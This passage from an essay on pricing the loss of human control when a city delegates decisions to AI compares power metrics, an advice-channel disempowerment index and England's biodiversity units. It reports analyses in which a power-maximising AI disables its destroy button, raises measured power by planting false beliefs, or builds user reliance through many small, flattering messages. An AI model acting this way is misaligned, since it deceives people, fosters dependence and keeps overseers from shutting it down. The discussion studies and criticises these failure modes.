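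If a town doubles in size and every resident has as much power as before, P falls by one bit, so the formula, read literally, would count births as lost control. An accountant could avoid this by comparing only states with the same people in them. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about population ethics, and about who counts as human, when the metric covers very large groups.

### Adding up over time

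The metric then runs P forward over the possible futures, which gives long-term power, L:

L = −log₂ E[(the sum over future steps u of γ^u × 2^(−η P at step u))^ρ]

Here E is the average over what might happen, and γ is now the AI system's own discount factor. A larger η (eta) penalises uneven power over time, and a larger ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty.

This step gives a way to count a delegation that lasts. Suppose P is 2 bits a year without the grant system and 1 bit with it. Set η and ρ to 1, discount each year by 0.95 and, for simplicity, assume an infinite future. A permanent handover then lowers L by 1 bit, while a trial limited to the first year lowers it by 0.07, about a fourteenth as much. Heitzig and Potham also describe using the metric as a limit, which avoids having to weigh lost power against other benefits. An act would be permissible only if expected long-term power would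 be at least as high as if today's level continued.

### What the metric rewards

The only experiment so far, in the 2025 paper, is very small. A simulated person stands behind a locked door in a small grid of squares, and a robot learns by trial and error to raise that person's power, with every open square counted as a place the person might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. The other results are calculations about simplified situations, and several are relevant to how a charge would work.

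Adding a confirmation step can count as a gain in capability. Suppose a person wants an AI system to do either A or B and gives the wrong instruction 10 percent of the time. With γ at 0.99, the person's capability for each goal is 0.89 if the system obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice gives slightly less because of the delay. The 2025 paper recommended asking twice, but its formula left out the time taken by the final, successful round. A council that added one confirmation step to its software would lower its charge.

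Promises can also count as gains, because people plan better when they know how the system will react. Dangerous options often count as losses. In one calculation, the system would hand over a pill that causes a permanent coma only if it estimated the chance of the person taking it at below roughly one in a million.

The calculation about off switches is more troubling. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and each available button adds 1 bit. The 2026 paper finds that the system will keep its pause button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in 11. It will disable its destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it, because destroying the system would permanently reduce the person's power by 10 bits. With a unit based on this metric, measured control could therefore rise when citizens lost the right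 to permanently dismiss a very helpful system.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when total human power rises, so they may not be undesirable. They also suggest adding to the model a small, constant chance that the system fails or becomes corrupt, and subtracting human power in the calculation once the system is corrupt. That would give some value to people's ability to manage without the system, though somebody would have to choose the chance of failure.

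A system can also raise P by deceiving people. In one example, two people do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect if they expect the other to cooperate. If the system leads both to expect defection, both cooperate, and each attains their goal with probability 3/4. With accurate beliefs, one would attain their goal for certain and the other with probability 1/3. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the false beliefs raise P by about 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the system's model predicts.

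### An adviser whose influence grows

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures what one person loses to an AI system that can only talk. Let ε (epsilon) be the fraction of the person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. After each message,

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where δ is how fast reliance fades and η, which here has nothing to do with the η in L, is how strongly the message builds it. A flattering answer has a high η. A regulator who checked ε on the first day would be measuring something that the adviser's own messages go on to change.

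The index compares what the person could have attained alone, from the start, with what they can attain now under the adviser. It has three parts:

index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

Displacement is the harm that past advice has done to the person's situation. Channel loss is the gap between what they could attain alone from that situation and what they can guarantee no matter what the adviser tells them. The benevolence credit is how much better the actual adviser is than the worst possible one.

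Take an official who can read each day's files carefully, which is worth 1, or skim them, which is worth 0. Alone, she would always read carefully. If 30 percent of her behaviour follows the software's advice, she can guarantee only 0.7 a day. When the software recommends skimming, the index is 0.3. When it recommends careful reading, she still gets the full 1, the credit is 0.3 and the index is zero. In Barry's terms, the second official is lucky. A charge for lost control should therefore use the channel loss, which is 0.3 for both officials, because the full index measures how much worse off they are. (Displacement is zero here because each day starts afresh.)

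Oberman's numerical example shows how reliance could build up. The adviser's designers reward it for approval, which rises one for one with reliance. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 immediately, closes a hundredth of the remaining gap to full reliance, and so raises approval in later rounds, each discounted by a further 5 percent. Sent at the start of a session, such a message adds about 0.097 to later approval if the session has 15 rounds and 0.102 if it has 16, so it is worth sending only in the longer session. If the sessions never reset and reliance never fades, then under Oberman's formula the adviser sends 64 such messages in a row, after which the person follows the advice 47 percent of the time. The first message adds 0.010 to reliance and the last adds 0.005, so someone checking any one message would find little wrong.

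Limiting ε caps the channel loss but doesn't undo displacement. Short sessions remove the incentive but don't cap the influence that a trusting user grants from the start. Even a small ε can matter over a long period. Under Oberman's bound, with a discount factor of 0.9, an influence of 5 percent per step could eliminate up to half of the total value the person could have had.

Oberman acknowledges several limits of the index. It always compares people with their original selves, so it doesn't account for skills that fade with disuse. It also leaves out changes in what people want and covers only one relationship at a time. The model excludes cases where a person hears "turn left", infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route, although advice helps people most when they use it this way.

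### Who writes the list, and who builds the model

A charge based on human power would depend heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the supplier splits "poorest first" into ten versions, one for each way of measuring income, a change no household would notice. The list now has 13 goals, of which the software carries out 12 with probability 0.99. The average under the contract without withdrawal is now 0.91, which turns a loss of 0.16 into a gain of 0.01.

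Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the result in this way. To avoid this, their 2026 paper drops the separate list and treats each possible state of the world as a goal. But the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. The 2025 paper had rejected the similar choice of using single final states as goals, partly because it behaves badly when someone refines the model.

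Oberman avoids the list in two ways. The first compares whole sets of attainable futures. One situation gives people at least as much power as another if they could do at least as well in it for every possible goal. This needs no weights, but it often gives no answer. Both of the council's contracts improve three priorities and worsen one, so the comparison can't rank either against keeping the officials. If withdrawal restored the fourth priority to the full 0.9, the second contract would be at least as good for every priority, and the council would have lost nothing by any reasonable measure. The second way, which the index uses, considers only the goals the person started with. That suits an official with one job better than a council whose priorities change at elections.

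The model of the world is another weak point. Someone has to estimate how likely officials are to succeed at each priority with and without the software, including priorities nobody has chosen yet. Heitzig and Potham worry about "convenient" models that lead to wishful thinking, especially about how people behave, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. A supplier who would pay less if withdrawal were easy has an incentive to assume that it is. The council could check some of the estimates by practising, for instance by putting families with babies first for one month without the software, but it could hardly do this for every goal on a long list.

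### Why the amounts of separate acts need not add up

Suppose a resident can bring about any of four outcomes for certain, and three acts each close one of them. The first act causes a loss of 0.42 bits, the second 0.58 and the third 1, for a total of 2. If three analysts each measured one act against the original four options, each would report 0.42, and the sum of 1.25 would miss more than a third of the loss. Assigning a loss to each act would require knowing the order of the acts or averaging over possible orders, as the Shapley–Shubik index does.

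For one person, acts in unrelated areas do add up, as the axiom requires. A resident who loses a bit of choice about housing and a bit about schooling has lost 2 bits. For several people, Heitzig and Potham show that their other conditions rule this out. Very small acts come close, because the formula for P implies that a small change in one person's power changes P by roughly

ξ × weight × change in I

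where the weight is that person's share of the sum inside the logarithm. With ξ at 1, a resident with 1 bit weighs eight times as much as one with 4 bits. Small amounts nearly add, as dollars of climate damage do for small changes in emissions.

Even then, totals for separate towns can't be added. If every resident loses 0.14 bits through a delegation, P falls by 0.14 in both a village of 200 people and a city of a million. The two amounts are comparable only if a single calculation covers everyone in both places.

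The formula for P also leaves out what people can do only together, such as performing a symphony in Dworkin's orchestra example. A ban on strikes would barely lower anyone's score, since no single worker can shut a factory. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could assign a power to every group and build the total from those, though even thirty workers form more than a billion possible groups.

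### Buttons that nobody can read

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines an AI that gives you a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The post observes that you aren't particularly empowered. Yet POWER would give you an enormous score, because it assumes that whoever holds the remote presses the best button for each goal.

Heitzig and Potham's metric deals with this case because it counts what people would actually attain given what they know. In the 2025 paper, an AI system can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons that decide which. If the buttons have labels, a careful person has close to 1 bit. Without labels, the person presses at random and attains either goal half the time, which gives log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. If the system does A and offers no buttons, the person has 0 bits, which is still more than with unlabeled buttons.

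Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose less accurately as the number of options grows. They find that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately someone chooses. When β and ζ are both 2, that is about six. Six options give this person 1.1 bits and a hundred give −1.1, so a supplier couldn't lower the council's charge by adding settings that would only confuse officials.

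In another example, a robot opens boxes of switches. Some have labels people can read, but more have labels only the robot can read. The robot gives the person the readable switches and keeps the rest, because the rest would add nothing to the person's score. The robot's growing collection doesn't lower the score either. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem if human power is also rising.

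The reply works only if the model is right about what people understand. If the grant software had 40 settings and the officials could use five, the metric would count only what those five let the councillors achieve. Somebody would first have to find out which five the officials could use, because the supplier's manual would simply list all 40.

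## Do the units agree when applied to the same delegations?

Suppose one city hands three jobs to AI systems. System A renews 50,000 residents' parking permits a year, worth £50 each, under a rule that the council can revoke within a week. System B decides once a year how to invest the city's £400 million pension fund. System C reads 40 proposals before each of 12 council votes and picks five for the councillors to vote on. Together, the 12 votes decide how the city spends £30 million. The cases and figures are invented.

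Some of the units need further assumptions. Suppose each permit uses 1,000 tokens, each proposal 20,000, and the fund's market research 2 million. Suppose a permit is worth £50 to a resident who might have been refused one, so the stake in the permits equals the sum involved. Suppose also that the best and worst portfolios differ by 0.1 percent of the fund, or £400,000, and that the best use of the £30 million does £10 million more good than the worst.

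For attainable outcomes, the calculation uses Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power with ζ set to 2, and treats the council as one person and the fund's trustees as another. Someone who can secure any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

- Permits: the council could have put any of eight rules into effect for certain. It can still get any of them by revoking the system, with probability 0.99. The loss is log₂ 8 − log₂ (8 × 0.99²), or about 0.03 bits.
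- Pension fund: the trustees could have chosen any of four portfolios, and the system now makes the same choice whatever they want. The loss is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
- Shortlists: the councillors could have passed any of the 40 proposals, and can now pass only the system's five. The loss is log₂ 40 − log₂ 5, or 3 bits a vote. If the 12 votes concern unrelated matters, it comes to 36 bits.

| Unit | A: permits | B: pension fund | C: shortlists | Order, largest first |
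|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50,000 | 1 | 12 | A, C, B |
| Tokens | 50 million | 2 million | 9.6 million | A, C, B |
| Sum of money | £2.5 million | £400 million | £30 million | B, C, A |
| Stake | £2.5 million | £0.4 million | £10 million | C, A, B |
| AI share of final decisions | 100% | 100% | 0% | A and B tie, then C |
| AI's voting power | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tie, then C |
| Attainable outcomes lost | 0.03 bits | 2 bits | 36 bits | C, B, A |

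Ranking the three systems by money reverses their order when ranked by decisions. The shortlists rank first on two units but score zero on two others, because the councillors still cast every vote.

Under both the AI share and voting power, the permits and the pension fund also count as equal losses, though the council wrote the permit rule and can take the job back within a week. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, rules and authority. The permits fit that description well, but only the last row reflects it.

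The figures in the last row depend heavily on assumptions, though. If the trustees could have divided the fund among ten kinds of asset in steps of 1 percent, they would have had about 4.3 trillion portfolios to choose from. The fund's loss would then rise to 42 bits, above the shortlists' 36. The shortlists' figure also depends on whether the councillors can revive a rejected proposal. If they could do so with probability 0.9, their loss would fall to about 3 bits, while every other figure in their column stayed the same.

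### What the city would pay

A charge of £1 a decision and a charge of 0.1 percent of the money involved would produce these bills.

| Charge | A: permits | B: pension fund | C: shortlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 a decision | £50,000 | £1 | £12 |
| 0.1% of the sum | £2,500 | £400,000 | £30,000 |

The choice of global warming potential, which is also a convention, changed the bill for a methane leak about eightfold. Here the choice of unit changes the pension fund's bill by a factor of 400,000. Adjusting the rate would not fix this, because a higher rate raises all three bills in proportion and leaves their order the same. Levying both charges would still leave the shortlists with the smallest bill, at £30,012, compared with £52,500 for the permits and £400,001 for the fund.

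If the permit system saved the city 80p a permit, or £40,000 a year, the charge per decision would lead the council to go back to clerks. The same charge would give it almost no reason to reconsider the shortlists, since £12 wouldn't cover an hour of an official's time.

In real data, too, counts give more weight to work done in many small actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, from business customers' use of its models. Anthropic warns that this method over-represents deployments that make many small calls. Software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file repeatedly, made up nearly half the sample.

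### A working unit for unlike habitats

Ecologists have a similar problem, because a hectare of heath and a hectare of reedbed have no obvious common measure. England adopted one anyway. Since early 2024, most new construction projects there have had to leave at least 10 percent more biodiversity than they found, and developers count it in biodiversity units. Defra's *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024), a post from the government department for the environment, describes a decade of work on the formula, which for land is

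units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness reflects how rare and species-rich a type of habitat is, and runs from 0 to 8. Condition measures how close a patch is to the best state its habitat can reach, and runs from 0 to 3. Strategic significance rises from 1 to 1.15 where a local nature plan favours the site. A two-hectare field of medium distinctiveness (4) in moderate condition (2), outside any such plan, has 2 × 4 × 2 × 1, or 16 units. A developer who builds on all of it must provide 17.6 units.

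New habitat is worth fewer units if it is difficult to create, slow to mature or far from the building site. If it lies beyond the neighbouring districts, its units count for half.

Multiplying decisions by pounds, unlike adding them, doesn't require anyone to say how many pounds one decision is worth. Changing a unit, such as measuring fields in acres instead of hectares, would multiply every score by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. But a product relies on the ratios within each scale. It treats a habitat with a distinctiveness of 8 as worth exactly four times one with a distinctiveness of 2, and no measurement establishes that ratio.

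People also have to supply many of the scores. An earlier version of the formula included a factor for connectivity between habitats. *Evaluating natural capital performance of urban development through system dynamics* applied that version in London and used expert opinion for condition, location and connectivity because suitable field data were lacking. Such scores need not be arbitrary. *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks* cites research in which experts gave consistent overall scores for habitat quality, though it also says concerns about trading one attribute for another within such a score are reasonable.

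### How well the units track wildlife

*England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared the metric's units with long-running wildlife records from 24 sites. Jo Treweek, a co-author, had helped develop the framework behind the metric. Units rose with most measures of plant life, but with none of the measures of birds or butterflies.

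Even for plants the link was weak. Each extra unit was associated with about 1 percent more species. The sites ranged from 2 to 24 units per hectare, so the highest-scoring land would have 12 times the units of the lowest but only about a quarter more plant species. But the metric is meant to reward rarity as well as variety, and plants on higher-scoring land did have slightly smaller ranges and had declined more in the past.

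The results for animals rest on less evidence. Only eight sites had bird records and 13 had butterfly records, and the researchers had to average the units along the routes that observers walked. They could have missed a weak relationship. Still, they expect a 10 percent gain in units to bring small gains for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies unless someone also manages the land for particular species.

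### How landowners and developers respond

Landowners can create habitat and sell the units to developers who can't meet the requirement on their own sites. Duffus, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026), in *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market*, examined all 84 such projects from the first 16 months. The projects covered about 2,800 hectares, and one habitat, "other neutral grassland", made up 44 percent of the habitat landowners planned. Overall, the projects added 553 hectares of grassland and about one hectare of wetland.

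The formula probably explains much of this. For a farmer who starts with cropland, that grassland and mixed scrub yield the most units per hectare. Some nationally important habitats yield fewer, or even a negative number, because the formula penalizes habitats that are difficult to create and slow to mature. Designers included these penalties to discourage developers from destroying such habitats, but the penalties also discourage landowners from creating them.

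More encouragingly, developers bought few units of the most distinctive habitats, which Duffus and colleagues take as a sign that developers are avoiding damage to these habitats. But the main reason is a set of rules outside the formula. By the formula alone, one hectare of the best habitat in good condition equals 12 hectares of poor, undistinctive land, since both come to 24 units. Under Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), most recently updated in June 2026, developers can't make that exchange. They generally have to replace any highly distinctive habitat they destroy with the same type. Defra also describes the units as a proxy and asks users to treat them as relative values.

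Demand has been very low. By May 2025, developers had bought about 2 percent of the registered area of planned grassland.

### Multiplying decisions, money and AI share

The city could try the same approach and multiply the number of decisions by the average sum and by AI's share. The number of decisions then cancels out, because multiplying it by the average sum gives the total (50,000 permits at £50 each is £2.5 million). The score is therefore the total sum multiplied by AI's share, which is £2.5 million for the permits, £400 million for the fund and zero (£30 million × 0) for the shortlists. If the city used stakes instead of sums, the shortlists would still score zero, even though they have the largest stake of the three.

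A zero does less harm in the habitat formula. Tarmac has a distinctiveness of 0 and supports very little wildlife, so a thousand hectares of it should score nothing. The AI share of the shortlists is zero only because it includes the final votes but not the selection that came before them.

One fix is to start the scale above zero. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risks of AI agents in settings such as trading and credit, rates autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. It also gives advice to a human decision-maker a substantial score for potential harm, 5 out of 10. Suppose the city multiplied its stakes by such an autonomy score, giving the shortlists 1 and the other two systems 5.

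| Autonomy scale | A: permits | B: pension fund | C: shortlists | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 12.5 | 2 | 10 | A, C, B |
| 1 to 3 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 10 | C, A, B |

The shortlists rank first or second depending on the number of steps in the scale, and that number is a matter of taste. Scales of this kind only put cases in order, but multiplying their labels treats them as amounts.

A better fix would replace the AI share with a measure of how much the system changes the result. Oberman proposes that a measure of an adviser's power should be zero when its messages change nothing, and should equal a direct decision-maker's power when the person always complies. Suppose that in two of the 12 votes the councillors would have passed the same proposal from the full list of 40. The shortlists would then score 10/12, and their weighted stake would be £8.3 million, the largest of the three.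 To calculate that score, the city would need to know what councillors would have chosen from the full list. It could estimate this by giving them the full list in a few randomly chosen votes, if they agreed to read it.

Averaging the factors also avoids the zero. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) proposes an index of how much authority has passed to AI. The index averages four components, including the proportion of decisions that go through without human override. A system that scored 0 on that component and 1 on the other three would get 0.75. But an average lets a low score on one component offset a high score on another, so a city could lower its index by adding a ceremonial override to a system it couldn't do without.

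Anthropic's researchers had a Claude model rate each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and plotted the two scores on separate axes. Moving containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. Multiplying the averages would make the two tasks look nearly equal, at 13.9 and 12.9. The researchers also recorded separately that about 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, which a product of risk and autonomy would not show.

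### Is a crude price better than none?

Without a charge, the city's accounts record lost control as zero, which everybody who worries about the problem thinks is wrong. The best argument for a rough unit is that even a bad estimate may be closer to the truth.

That depends on which acts the charge changes. Suppose someone knew the yearly harm from each system in pounds.

| | A: permits | B: pension fund | C: shortlists |
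|---|---|---|---|
| Savings to the city | £40,000 | £150,000 | £50,000 |
| Harm from lost control | £1,000 | £200,000 | £300,000 |

The city should keep only the permit system. The results below apply if the city keeps every system that saves more than the charge, and the charge only moves money from the city to the national government.

| Charge | Systems the city keeps | Savings minus harm |
|---|---|---|
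| None | A, B, C | −£261,000 |
| £1 a decision | B, C | −£300,000 |
| 0.1% of the sum | A, C | −£211,000 |
| 0.2% of the sum | A | +£39,000 |

The charge per decision is worse than no charge, because it stops the one harmless delegation and leaves the two harmful ones. The charge on money does a little good at 0.1 percent. At 0.2 percent it produces the best possible result, even though the fund is charged four times the harm it does and the shortlists only a fifth of theirs. Defenders of a rough unit can fairly point out that a charge doesn't need to be accurate, as long as it stops the delegations that should be stopped and allows the others.

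Their opponents can answer that nobody knows the harms in the second row. If the city knew them, it could charge for them directly and would not need a unit. Without that knowledge, an official can't tell whether a proposed charge resembles the second line of results or the fourth. The habitat market also shows that people respond to the formula they are given, including the parts its designers got wrong.

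A unit that people already use is easier to correct than one that has only been proposed. Developers and landowners have to record their habitats and sales on a public register, which let Duffus and colleagues detect the tilt towards grassland within 16 months. They recommend that governments simulate such incentives before launching a market. If the city had to log every shortlist, researchers could at least study what the system tends to leave out.

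Correcting the scores can come too late to reverse some choices, though. Landowners who planted grassland to earn units have signed agreements to maintain it for at least 30 years, even if the scores change. A council that dismissed its policy staff because the charge on shortlists was only £12 might also struggle to replace them.

A number can also lead people to neglect what it omits. The OEP's *Review of Evidence*, produced for England's environmental watchdog, examined the official index of species abundance, which has grown from 670 to 1,195 species but includes very few from the sea. It warns of "skewed incentives and missed opportunities" if the government concentrates on raising the index rather than on biodiversity more generally. Similarly, a city with a target for fewer delegated decisions would have reason to start with parking permits, which are numerous but minor.

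A crude charge seems defensible for similar delegations, such as permit systems in different cities, because errors in the unit would affect them all in much the same way. It is much harder to defend across permits, pensions and council agendas, where the ranking of the charges depends on the unit chosen.

### A separate unit for each domain

England's metric has three separate units, for land, hedgerows and watercourses, and Defra forbids adding them together, trading one kind for another or converting between them. A developer has to achieve the 10 percent gain in each kind of unit on the site, so extra grassland can't make up for a lost stream.

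The city could divide its delegations in the same way. It might count routine cases by the number of decisions that no official checks, investments by the stake, and agendas by the options that councillors can still choose, with a separate limit or price for each. This would close a loophole in the single count, under which a city that gave its permits back to clerks could offset all 12 shortlists and still have 49,988 decisions to spare.

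The drawback is that separate units provide no way to compare options across domains. If the city could afford either two permit clerks or one analyst to check the shortlists, decisions and bits would give it no common scale for choosing between them. The councillors would have to make that choice themselves, which may be appropriate for a policy meant to protect human judgment.

Separate units also need boundaries, and organisations would have reasons to blur them. If the system that drew up shortlists also sent residents their receipts, the city might try to register the whole system as routine administration. Boundaries are easier to check under England's habitat rules, because a surveyor can visit a site and see whether it contains a hedge.

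### Minimum levels of human participation

Defra does not convert the loss of irreplaceable habitats, such as ancient woodland and veteran trees, into units. A developer who damages them has to agree special compensation with the authorities. The equivalent for human control would be to set a minimum of human participation in certain decisions and not convert a shortfall into units. Moon and Boudreaux propose participation thresholds of this kind for high-stakes domains.

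Many people seem to rule out delegating some decisions to AI, whatever the gain in accuracy. When the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans do, 70.6 percent still said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. They weren't hostile to AI as such, since 77.2 percent said that a personal report from an AI on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to participate.

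Existing law already reserves some decisions for people. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses how to design AI agents for regulated work, treats European data protection law and the EU's AI Act as hard limits of this kind.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, shows how rules can combine several factors without multiplying them. A team rates how well defined a task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and the AI's record on such tasks. A table then converts these ratings into a tier of autonomy. One plausible set of ratings would give the permits Tier 4, the most independent, and the pension fund Tier 1. The shortlists would be "AI-restricted", because a poor selection could be serious and is difficult to verify. This order matches the one for attainable outcomes and requires no bits. But the table concerns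 the quality of work, not how much choice people keep. A good record alone would not lift the restriction on the shortlisting system, but if the task also became well defined and its results easy to verify, the system could be given more independence while the councillors' choice remained just as narrow.

A minimum also has to apply at the right point. If the law required only that elected people cast the final vote, the shortlists would already comply. Counting approvals would not be enough either. Anthropic found that people new to its coding agent let it act without approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Under a rule that required approval of every action, fewer approvals would count as less participation, even though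 users may have found a better way to supervise.

For the shortlists, a more useful minimum would let councillors add one proposal of their choosing to each list of five. Any of the 40 could then still win, so the loss measured by attainable outcomes would be zero. That figure assumes somebody reads the 35 proposals the system rejects for each vote. Over the 12 votes that is 420 proposals, or 210 hours of work a year at half an hour each. If the city didn't pay for those hours, councillors could still add a proposal but would seldom know which one to add.
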